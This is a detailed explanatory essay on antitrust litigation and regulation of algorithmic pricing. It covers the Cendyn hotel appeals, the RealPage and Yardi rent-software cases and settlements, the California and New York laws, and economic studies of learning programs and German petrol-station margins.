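The hotels also argued that they could not have fixed prices through Cendyn because each kept the final say over its own rates. The Third Circuit responded by quoting a 1942 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Masonite*: "Prices are fixed when they are agreed upon". An agreement to follow recommended prices is unlawful even if the parties sometimes depart from them. The court said that a claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely charged other prices, but the guests alleged 90% compliance and said the program made departures inconvenient.

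Both appeals courts treat how often hotels override recommended prices as evidence of whether an agreement existed, but neither accepts the mere power to override as a defence if one did. Bea wrote that non-binding recommendations would not protect hotels that had all agreed to follow them. He discussed a 1960 case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association for circulating a price list. Dealers were free to depart from the list, but they had agreed to use it as their starting point.

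Judge Williams had also faulted the Atlantic City guests for failing to explain how the algorithm pooled or exchanged the hotels' data. The Third Circuit held that she had asked for too much, because Cendyn's software is proprietary and the guests could not describe how it worked before Cendyn had to hand over any documents. The court found it enough to allege that private data from every hotel went into the software and came back to each hotel as a recommended price.

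This is fair to plaintiffs, who would otherwise need evidence they can get only once the case moves forward. But it also lets a case proceed on a description of the program that may be wrong. The court said it was making no assumptions about how Cendyn's software worked, yet it also drew support from the general tendency of pricing algorithms to rely on pooled data. That tendency shows little about whether Cendyn's program used one client's private figures to advise another.

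The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief supporting the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that use the same pricing formulas in a spreadsheet would now be breaking the law. The Third Circuit agreed that using common software is not unlawful in itself, but said each station would work separately, whereas Rainmaker allegedly collected private data from hotels across most of the market and priced their rooms like a single decision-maker. The judges borrowed a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that if it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to collect every firm's confidential price strategy and tell them all what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm too.

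### The claim that the Las Vegas guests dropped

The Las Vegas guests originally brought two claims. The first, like the claim in Atlantic City, alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in which the hotels agreed among themselves to buy Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The Nevada trial judge, Miranda Du, dismissed it because the guests had not alleged enough facts to suggest such an agreement. The guests defended this claim in their appeal briefs but then abandoned it, so Bea did not decide whether Judge Du was right to dismiss it.

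The guests' remaining claim was that the hotels' individual licence contracts with Cendyn, taken together, had raised room prices. Nobody disputed that the hotels had signed these contracts, so the guests did not have to prove that an agreement existed, which is the hardest part of most section 1 cases. But section 1 covers only agreements that restrain trade, so they still had to show how a software licence restrained competition for hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip.

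Bea held that it did not. Cendyn does not compete with the hotels, so its contracts with them could not be agreements between competitors. He also did not regard Cendyn as a supplier in the market for rooms, since a hotel can rent out a room without pricing software. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who may improve a hotel's profits but plays no part in providing the rooms. He thought the licences looked like ordinary sales contracts.

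He then considered whether the licences had changed the hotels' reasons or ability to compete. On the first question, he imagined a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. The hotels might all start charging extra for late check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others. On the second, he noted that the licences neither required a hotel to accept any recommended rate nor stopped it from buying other software. He wrote that if every contract that preceded a price rise required a full antitrust inquiry, a hotel might have to defend its room rates after hiring someone to paint the dining room.

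If none of the licences restrained competition individually, the court could not find a restraint by considering them as a set. If "set" meant that the hotels had acted together, the guests were reviving the claim they had abandoned. Higher prices did not prove a restraint either, because prices can also rise without one.

Bea said in a footnote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. The Las Vegas guests alleged that every hotel gave Cendyn private data, but not that Cendyn shared one hotel's data with another or used it to advise another. The court also left open whether a hotel restrains trade if it decides on its own to give a third party binding control over its prices.

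The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision and criticised the panel for insisting on a causal link between the licences and a separate restraint (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*). The court declined to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025), and the Supreme Court refused to review it on 20 April 2026.

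### Whether the two courts disagree

Alston & Bird's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Suit Against Atlantic City Hotels* (2026) describes a split between the courts in "a nearly identical case involving the same software". The Atlantic City hotels had also called the two cases nearly identical when they asked the Third Circuit to consider *Gibson*, according to Law360's *Cornish-Adebiyi et al v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc. et al*. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, suggests that the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review.

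Arnold & Porter thinks the rulings are largely compatible because the guests alleged different things. The Atlantic City guests pursued the claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, which the Las Vegas guests had dropped. Unlike the Las Vegas guests, the Atlantic City guests also alleged that the program pooled private data. They further alleged that the hotels usually accepted the recommended rates and faced tight limits on overriding them, whereas Bea found no allegation that the Las Vegas hotels had to accept the recommended rates.

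The two complaints differ less over acceptance than they seem to. The Las Vegas complaint also contained Cendyn's 90% figure and alleged that managers needed special permission to override a rate, though it did not explain who could get that permission or how. The Atlantic City guests added the allegations about scoring and "extreme circumstances", which make the program sound more controlling, but both groups agreed that hotels could reject its advice.

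The other two differences are real, and they make it hard to find a direct conflict between the holdings. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the use of Cendyn's software suggested an agreement among the Las Vegas hotels, and the Third Circuit did not decide whether the licences alone restrained trade. The Third Circuit disagreed more clearly with the trial judges. Judge Du found that the Las Vegas complaint did not plausibly suggest an agreement, and Judge Williams followed her reasoning in New Jersey before the Third Circuit reversed.

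The appeals courts' reasoning is still in some tension. Bea wrote that even if every hotel knew its competitors were using the software, each hotel's decision to use it would be lawful parallel conduct unless the hotels had agreed. The Third Circuit allowed an inference of agreement from what the hotels allegedly knew, together with the pooled data, the acceptance rate and the price movements. If a future plaintiff in Nevada alleged all of this, the Ninth Circuit would have to decide whether to accept the same inference.

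The differences between the complaints may not reflect differences in the software. Both groups of guests described products from the same vendor, Cendyn. Unless Cendyn ran them differently in the two cities, the program used one hotel's private data to advise its competitors either in both cities or in neither. The Atlantic City guests may now find out which, because the Third Circuit sent their case back to New Jersey. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026), published on 1 September, mentions no further appeal. No petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review had been reported by early December 2026, although one may have been filed.

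### Shared data without more

Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that the outcome of these cases depends on whether competitors' data was pooled. In their view, a claim could survive if it alleges that competitors gave private, sensitive information to a vendor that pooled it to recommend prices, and would fail without that allegation. *Segal v. Amadeus*, a case about luxury hotels that a federal court in Illinois dismissed on 31 March 2026, shows why both the pooling and the recommendations matter.

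Ryan Segal, a hotel guest, sued several luxury chains that subscribed to Demand360, a product of the software company Amadeus. He claimed that the hotels used it to exchange information about future occupancy and that this let them raise prices. The court found that exchanging information does not by itself violate antitrust law (Perlman, *Luxury Hotels, Amadeus Escape Info Exchange Case*, 2026). An exchange can be evidence of a conspiracy, but the court held that it was not enough to show an actual agreement (Duff on Hospitality Law, *Amazon and OpenAI Push Ahead While Amadeus Scores a Court Win*, 2026). The judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so Segal cannot file the same claim again.

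The hotels argued in an August 2025 brief, summarised by MLex (2025), that Demand360 gave subscribers only aggregated occupancy data and that Segal admitted it did not reveal competitors' private prices. A hotel that learns from such data that its city will be 85% full next weekend still has to decide what to charge. It could raise its rate because demand is strong, or cut it to fill its empty rooms before its rivals fill theirs. The Atlantic City guests allege that Cendyn's program also set the rate, and that the hotels nearly always accepted it.

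The Third Circuit's ruling four months later does not contradict *Segal*, because it also treated an exchange of information as evidence of an agreement, not as an offence in itself. The court had more to consider alongside the exchange, including the recommended rates, the limits on overrides and several years of rising prices. If discovery shows that Cendyn calculated each hotel's rates without using competing hotels' private data, the guests will also lose the exchange as evidence, and with it much of what distinguished their case from the one in Las Vegas.

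## Rent-setting software: RealPage and Yardi

A group of California renters lost a case against Yardi, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, because the program's source code contradicted their account of how it used landlords' data. Other renters are still suing over Yardi's software in Washington State. A larger dispute, over software from Yardi's competitor RealPage, has mostly ended in settlements. In all of these cases, the plaintiffs cited the product's features and the vendor's marketing as evidence of what the vendor and the landlords intended.

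### What RealPage's features were supposed to prove

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and amended its complaint in January 2025 to add several large landlords as defendants (Federal Register, 2025). The department alleged that competing landlords had agreed to give RealPage private information about their rents and leases, which its software used to advise all of them.

RealPage had three pricing programs. According to the complaint (Federal Register, 2025), two of them, AIRM and YieldStar, used rivals' private data to recommend a rent for each type of flat. They then used more of this data, including figures on future occupancy, to price individual flats. RealPage had also trained AIRM on such data. The third program, LRO, relied mainly on data that landlords themselves entered about their competitors.

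The pooled data was the main evidence of an agreement. A landlord who reveals how many flats will be empty next month gives competitors an advantage, unless they reveal the same. Chief Judge Waverly Crenshaw, who oversaw the renters' suits against RealPage in Tennessee, made this point in 2023 and called the exchange the "most persuasive evidence of horizontal agreement". The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2024) repeats the passage. But landlords can agree to pool data without agreeing on rents, and the department used other features to connect the two.

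RealPage allegedly pushed clients to turn on a setting that accepted its recommendations automatically. Rejecting a recommendation took more time and effort than accepting one. RealPage's pricing advisers also served as a "check and balance" on property managers, which the department said was meant to raise the acceptance rate. If all this is true, landlords had largely handed their pricing over to RealPage, which discouraged them from taking it back. The advisers look suspicious because a cartel needs some way to discourage cheating. But a software company also wants clients to use what they have paid for, and a landlord's head office may want someone to stop site managers from cutting rents to fill a building before their bonuses are due.

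The department also objected to what it called "features designed to limit rental price decreases". These features are better evidence of purpose than the others, because forecasting demand does not obviously require treating a fall in rent differently from a rise. But a landlord might want to be slow to cut rents whatever competitors do, because existing tenants will ask for the same reduction if the flat next door is listed online for $200 less.

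RealPage denied all of this. In a June 2024 statement that appears in Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*, it said that it used anonymous, aggregated data and that customers accepted its recommendations less than half of the time. In a later case, RealPage said in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that each customer could adjust more than 100 settings, that the software often recommended lower rents, and that no customer had ever seen another's data. It added that current versions did not use competitors' private data to generate recommendations.

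That last point does little to answer the complaint, which was about earlier versions. The acceptance rate is a better answer, but its strength depends on what RealPage counted as acceptance. Suppose the software recommends $1,850 for a flat and the landlord advertises it at $1,840. The landlord has rejected the recommendation, but it almost certainly determined the rent. If the landlord had advertised the flat at $1,650, the rejection would be good evidence of an independent decision. A single acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

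### The company's own words

The Justice Department cited statements by RealPage as well as features of its software. ABC News' *Justice Department accuses RealPage of violating antitrust laws* quotes a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that held the whole industry down. The department's summary of its complaint quotes RealPage as saying that "a rising tide raises all ships". Another executive allegedly told a landlord that, with competitors' data, the landlord "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day".

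These remarks are evidence of RealPage's purpose. The remark about the $50 increase is the most useful because it connects that purpose to the use of competitors' data. If the data served only to make forecasts more accurate, it should sometimes turn a $50 increase into a $10 one. But an executive selling the product would naturally pick the more attractive example.

RealPage's remarks do not show what its customers wanted, but the department also had a comment from a landlord. The landlord allegedly liked the product because its algorithm used other subscribers' proprietary data, and added, "That's classic price fixing". The landlord may have been wrong about the law, but the comment shows that at least one customer knew subscribers' data was pooled. It is not evidence of what other landlords knew.

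### The settlement and its assumptions

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025. It admitted no wrongdoing, and it paid no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The Justice Department listed these main terms:

- **Live pricing:** when the software calculates a rent, it may not use competitors' private, competitively sensitive data.
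- **Training data:** RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It may not use data from active leases.
- **Geography:** the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- **Features:** RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned the prices of competing users.
- **Surveys and meetings:** RealPage must stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys. In meetings about the software, it may not discuss market trends based on private data.
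- **Supervision:** RealPage must accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government in its case against the landlords.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). In July, the landlord Willow Bridge reached a separate deal with the authorities (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

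The settlement proves nothing about what RealPage intended. A company may settle because it is guilty, or because a trial would cost more than redesigning its product. American antitrust law also prevents private plaintiffs from using a consent judgment as prima facie evidence against the defendant if the court entered it before hearing any testimony.

The terms show what the government thought was dangerous about the software. The limits on the data's age and geography reflect the assumption that landlords need recent, local data to coordinate. A model trained on old figures for all of Georgia can learn that rents rise in spring, but not that the building across the street has twelve empty flats and is about to cut its rents. The rule on features reflects the view that the software should not make it harder to lower a rent than to raise one.

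The settlement's rules apply regardless of what RealPage or the landlords intended. They apply equally to a vendor that set out to organise a cartel and to one that pooled data to improve its forecasts. They also allow the software to use public information, so it can still read the rent a competitor advertises in the morning and respond by lunchtime. The settlement therefore treats a program that tracks public prices as an independent decision-maker, even if all the landlords in a neighbourhood use it.

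### The remaining RealPage cases

The renters' suits in Tennessee have ended too. They began in late 2022 and early 2023 and named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). In approving them, the judge found the settlements fair to the renters but did not decide whether anyone had fixed rents.

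Some state cases continue. In July 2026 the Tennessee court ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords. They could not seek damages for their residents, because the renters' settlements had already covered those claims (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled the jury trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

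A June 2026 suit makes similar claims about Kalibrate, whose software recommends prices to petrol stations. Stations display their prices on roadside signs, so the plaintiffs' case will be stronger if they can show that the software used information that competitors do not display.

### *Duffy*: advertising as an invitation

In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, two renters in Washington State sued Yardi and ten landlords under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They claimed that landlords had given Yardi private data and followed the rents recommended by its program, then called RENTmaximizer. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the case. He was ruling at the pleading stage, as were the appeal judges who later revived the Atlantic City hotel case.

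Lasnik relied on *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, a 1939 Supreme Court case. The manager of a cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely did as he asked. The Court held that they had conspired, although there was no evidence that they had spoken to one another. It was enough that each distributor joined the plan knowing that it needed the others' cooperation.

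In *Duffy*, the alleged invitation was Yardi's advertising rather than a letter. Yardi allegedly promised landlords higher rents than a competitive market would allow. Existing clients publicly praised the program and said they no longer worried about competitors undercutting them. According to the complaint, the program worked only if landlords shared their data and accepted the recommended rents with little second-guessing. Lasnik held that a landlord who signed up in these circumstances could plausibly have accepted an invitation to join a common plan.

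An advertisement is a weaker invitation than the cinema manager's letter, because the distributors could see who else had received the letter and exactly what the manager was asking them to do. A landlord who reads that a program will help it "beat the market" may conclude that the vendor is organising the market, or may expect to do better than the landlord next door, which is competition. Public praise from existing clients helps the renters' case more, because it showed new clients who else was using the program and, allegedly, that undercutting was no longer a concern.

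Lasnik found other reasons to infer an agreement. He adopted Crenshaw's point about sharing data, and he thought a landlord acting alone would be unlikely to raise rents without considering how many flats stood empty.

The two judges disagreed about which legal standard applied. Crenshaw had allowed the renters' claim against RealPage to proceed under the rule of reason. He noted that they had not alleged an express agreement among the landlords or a complete handover of pricing to RealPage, and that economists had not yet studied this use of algorithms enough. Lasnik applied the per se rule. He thought Crenshaw had let doubts about whether an agreement existed affect the separate question of whether such an agreement would be lawful. In Lasnik's view, an agreement among competitors to fix prices was unlawful whatever technology they used.

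Lasnik's approach is more consistent. The novelty of an algorithm may be a good reason to doubt that landlords agreed to anything, but it doesn't make an agreement on prices less harmful. But his approach also makes the inference more important, because once a jury infers a price-fixing agreement from advertising and data-sharing, the landlords can no longer defend themselves by showing that rents did not rise.

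Lasnik warned that the conspiracy might not exist. The defendants could still show that Yardi had advertised the program differently, that landlords had provided no sensitive data, or that landlords had often ignored its recommendations.

### *Mach*: what the source code showed

Yardi made one of these arguments successfully in California. *Mach v. Yardi Systems* was a similar class action under the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. Judge Michael Markman let it past the pleading stage on much the same grounds as in *Duffy*. The parties then agreed to limit the first stage of discovery to how Yardi's software used its customers' data. Yardi handed over the source code of the program, now called Revenue IQ.

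The renters had alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords gave Yardi their confidential rents because the program would use everyone's rents to advise everyone. The evidence, which Markman describes in the order attached to the Alameda County Superior Court's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), did not support this:

- Landlords did enter their own rents into the system. But the code did not draw on those rents when it recommended prices to other customers, and Markman found that it could not do so.
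- The program could use rents from comparable buildings. The customer usually chose three to five of them for each type of flat, and the program did not suggest which ones to choose.
- Yardi obtained some of those rents by telephone. Its agents called landlords and pretended to be looking for a flat.
- An optional rule predicted how many flats a building would have available in 30 days. It applied nationwide weights, based partly on prices, to the building's own data.

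The phone calls weakened the renters' theory more than any other evidence. The renters' lawyers offered the calls as proof that the program used competitors' rents, and in a sense it did. But Markman pointed out that a company doesn't need to trick landlords into revealing their rents if they have agreed to provide them. He called the practice "the exact opposite" of the alleged agreement.

The nationwide weights are less clear-cut, because they came from pooled data that included prices. The program used them to predict vacancies, and Markman apparently did not think that using such general figures amounted to sharing one landlord's rents with another. The RealPage settlement, announced a month later, similarly allows models to be trained on old data at the state level.

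The renters then changed their argument, saying that the source of the data did not matter because Yardi had invited landlords to adopt a common pricing algorithm and they had accepted. Yardi had boasted in its marketing about raising rents. Markman replied that the marketing did not suggest that Yardi shared customers' data, that using the same software as a competitor is lawful, and that there was "no rim" connecting the landlords. In October 2025 he granted summary judgment to Yardi and the two landlords that had sought it with Yardi, and a final judgment followed. The ruling was the first at summary judgment in an algorithmic price-fixing case, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025).

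The source code was strong evidence of whether the program used one landlord's data to advise competitors. In *Duffy*, the inference of an agreement depended heavily on the idea that no landlord would share its data unless competitors did the same. If the program never used the data to advise competitors, landlords sacrificed nothing by entering it, and no agreement is needed to explain why they did.

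Source code can't show what landlords promised each other. Suppose ten landlords meet for lunch and agree to charge whatever Revenue IQ recommends. The program advises each landlord using only that landlord's own data and public rents. The landlords have still agreed on how to set their prices, but the code is the same as before the lunch. Markman recognised that such an agreement would be unlawful and found no evidence of one. However, the first phase of discovery had been about the software, so the renters had not had a full opportunity to search the landlords' emails for an agreement.

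Yardi (2025) called the ruling "a complete victory on the merits", but it has not ended *Duffy*. In March 2026 Lasnik dismissed ten out-of-state property managers because his court had no jurisdiction over them (Bloomberg Government, *Yardi Antitrust Case Trimmed as Judge Nixes Out-of-State Parties*, 2026). In October 2026 the court largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords (Law360, *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*). The renters can now look for the kind of evidence that was missing in *Mach*, but no court has found that Yardi or its customers fixed rents.

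### Did the software raise rents?

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the cost to renters, an average of $70 a month for each flat whose landlord used such software, or $3.8 billion in 2023. The council used an economic model to compare rents under coordination with rents under competition. The figure is therefore an estimate of how much coordination would cost, and weak evidence that landlords coordinated.

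*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, identifies which property managers had adopted pricing software and compares rents from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used the software raised rents faster than others when demand was strong and cut them faster when it was weak, which supports RealPage's claim that its programs respond to the market. But where more buildings used the software, rents were higher, even in buildings that did not use it. In the economists' tests, coordination fitted the data better than independent pricing. They estimated that it added about $25 a month to rents.

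The $25 estimate is more reliable because the economists tested for coordination before measuring it. The estimate is still uncertain because landlords may adopt the software first in cities where they expect rents to rise, and that effect is hard to separate from the software's. The data also ends before the rent increases of the early 2020s.

RealPage blames high rents on the shortage of housing and says that only a very small fraction of New York flats use its software. The shortage may well explain why rents are mostly as high as they are, but the software could still have added $25. The small market share is a better argument, at least in New York, since a few scattered buildings would have little power over the market. Even a reliable estimate of the increase would not show whether landlords agreed to anything, since lawful parallel conduct could have the same effect.

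### California and New York change the rules

California and New York have passed laws that make such cases easier to bring. California's AB 325, signed on the day of the *Mach* ruling, took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. The data need not be private, so the law could cover a program that uses only advertised rents.

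AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already unlawful. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. This second rule requires no agreement among competitors. It could apply to a vendor that threatens to cut off landlords who reject its advice, but the law does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether repeated calls from a pricing adviser are enough.

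The law also makes all Cartwright Act claims easier to plead. A complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This changes less than it appears to, because Lasnik did not require such facts in *Duffy* and the *Mach* renters got past the pleading stage without the new law. They lost at summary judgment because they lacked evidence, and the new pleading rule would not have helped them there.

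New York went much further. Its law applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses the data and recommends rents or other lease terms. If a landlord sets rents based on such recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard", the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord has never communicated with a competitor. Individuals face up to four years in prison, and companies face fines of up to $1 million.

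On the most natural reading of New York's law, prosecutors would need to show only that the landlord knew what kind of software it was using, or recklessly ignored the risk. They would not have to infer an agreement from the landlord's behaviour. Revenue IQ might well be covered, because it can use rents that Yardi's agents collected from other landlords. A New York landlord could then commit a crime by following Revenue IQ, even though renters' claims over the same program failed in California.

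RealPage challenged New York's law before it took effect in December 2025. It argued that software recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment and that the state could have targeted actual collusion instead. It also pointed out that one of the bill's sponsors had said the law might apply to small landlords who ask ChatGPT to analyse rents they find online. According to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026), the state's attorney general, Letitia James, replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that landlords who use the recommendations create a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Under the Sherman Act, proving such an arrangement would still require showing a "rim", meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves.

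On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the rule barring landlords from using such recommendations to set rents. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech. A state may restrict commercial speech if the restriction reasonably fits its goal, and she thought RealPage would probably show that this rule did not. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she considered RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

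New York's law removed the need to prove a real agreement, which made landlords easier to prosecute. But the change also made the law harder to defend, because it applied to landlords who had merely taken advice. In October James asked Caproni to reconsider and lift the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. RealPage has urged Caproni to keep it in place, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

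## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high: experiments, German petrol stations and Amazon's Nessie

In the hotel and rent cases, the plaintiffs could point to a vendor that served all the competitors. But two firms could buy different programs from different vendors and never communicate, and each program could still learn by trial and error to charge high prices because they are profitable. According to the economics paper *Learning to Charge More* (2025), American law generally allows this because the firms have not agreed to anything.

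Economists call this tacit collusion. They use "collusion" differently from lawyers, and many mean a pattern of pricing in which each seller keeps its price up because a cut would bring a costly response from the others. This definition doesn't require the sellers to have promised anything, so an economist can test a program for collusion without asking what its owner intended.

### Two programs in a simulated market

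*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work responds to. Two learning programs, acting as sellers in a simulated market, started with no information about the market or each other and set prices until their behaviour settled down. They used Q-learning, a method from 1989 that is far simpler than current AI models.

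The two sellers had the same costs and sold similar products. In each round, both chose at the same time from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The competitive price here is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price is the one that maximises their combined profit.

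Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous round. With 15 options per seller there are 225 such pairs, and for each pair the program kept a score for each of the 15 prices it could charge next, or 3,375 scores in all. A score is an estimate of all the profit, now and later, that would follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updated one score:

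$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

*s* is the pair of prices from the last round, *a* is the price the program has just charged, *π* is the profit it made, and *s′* is the new pair of prices. The learning rate *α* sets how far one round moves the score, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. Suppose *α* is 0.15, *δ* is 0.95, the old score is 10, the program earns 0.6, and the best score available in *s′* is 10.4. The round is then worth 0.6 + 0.95 × 10.4 = 10.48, and the score rises to 10.07.

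At first the programs picked prices at random, then they increasingly picked the price with the highest score. The researchers ended a session when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row.

To compare sessions, Calvano and colleagues used an index of profit:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

The index is 0 if the sellers earn only the competitive profit, *π*ᴺ, and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit, *π*ᴹ. If competition would give each seller $100 and monopoly $200, average earnings of $185 make the index 0.85. The index averaged 0.85 in the version of the experiment the researchers studied most closely, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

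### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to collude in the economists' sense. They might instead have learned badly and never found that a lower price would win more customers. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until two programs had settled on high prices, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both go back to setting prices as they had learned to.

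In the next round the rival cut its price too, to about 1.54 on average in sessions that had settled at 1.78, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The program that had made the cut also charged a low price in that round, even though it was free to return immediately to 1.78. Both prices then climbed, usually returning to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases the cut lost money for the program that made it, because the extra sales in one round did not make up for the low prices that followed.

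The best evidence that this is a learned strategy comes from the small price cuts. When the researchers forced one program down from 1.78 to about 1.70, both programs then cut their prices further before raising them again. If prices had merely been drifting back to their usual level, they would have risen from 1.70. The researchers also removed the conditions such a strategy needs. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a cut, and programs that give little weight to future profit are not deterred by a response. In both cases profits fell most of the way to the competitive level, with the index at 0.16 for one set of short-sighted programs. Earlier computer scientists had found high prices even among programs without memory, which does look like a failure to learn.

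Some evidence points the other way. Only about half of the sessions ended with each program making its best reply to the other, though the rest came close. The outcome also depends on details of the learning rule that have no obvious connection with punishment. *Learning to Charge More* describes a 2022 finding that programs which learn only from the prices they charge can keep prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also work out what they would have earned at prices they didn't charge end up competing.

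*Learning to Charge More* shows that two Q-learning programs can lock in to high prices permanently without any punishment, and that some starting scores make this certain. An engineer has to choose those scores, so a court could ask why she chose them. The high price was luck if she picked them at random, but trying several sets and keeping the one that locked in would suggest that she wanted high prices.

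So the forced cut can reveal a strategy in the program, at least for the programs that Calvano and colleagues built. It doesn't show that the owner intended that strategy, because the owner may only have told the program to maximise profit. But an owner who ran the test, saw the result and used the program anyway knew about the strategy, so the test is most useful in court when it is in the defendant's own files.

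### Is the learning fast enough?

Critics of these experiments usually object that the programs learn far too slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, and about 19 months for one that changed them every minute, during which its costs and competitors would change. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the time scale was an open issue, though they noted that prices begin to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals would have to resemble the real ones.

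*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) raises a more basic doubt, that there is no evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. In a separate article for competition lawyers, Calvano and colleagues themselves called algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is hard to assess. A simulation can't settle how serious it is, because that depends on which programs firms actually use.

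### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The economists had no list of the stations that had bought it, so they searched detailed price data for abrupt changes in measures such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if several of these measures jumped within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the jumps came in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

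Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For instance, a station already planning to charge more might be more likely to buy it. The economists therefore relied on adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which affect whether a station gets the software but are less likely to reflect that station's local conditions.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues measured German petrol stations' margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale price. Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations that had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did. The retail price rises by a smaller percentage. If a station makes 8 cents a litre on petrol that sells for €1.40, a 28% higher margin adds just over 2 cents to the price.

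The study's most informative comparison is between markets where one of two stations adopted the software and markets where both did. If the software raised margins by predicting demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained from it, and so should a station that adopted alone, but neither did. The working paper also found that margins started rising about a year after both stations had adopted, which is roughly what we would expect if the programs had to learn.

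That still leaves more than one explanation. Both stations may have bought the same product, and its vendor could have played the role that renters alleged RealPage played. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the study's authors, discusses possible coordination among buyers of a common program. The economists also could not inspect the software. They inferred from a station's behaviour that it used the software, and then inferred from prices what the software had done. The study is good evidence that algorithms can weaken competition, but a court would learn almost nothing from it about what a particular station owner had agreed to or intended.

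### Language models that set prices

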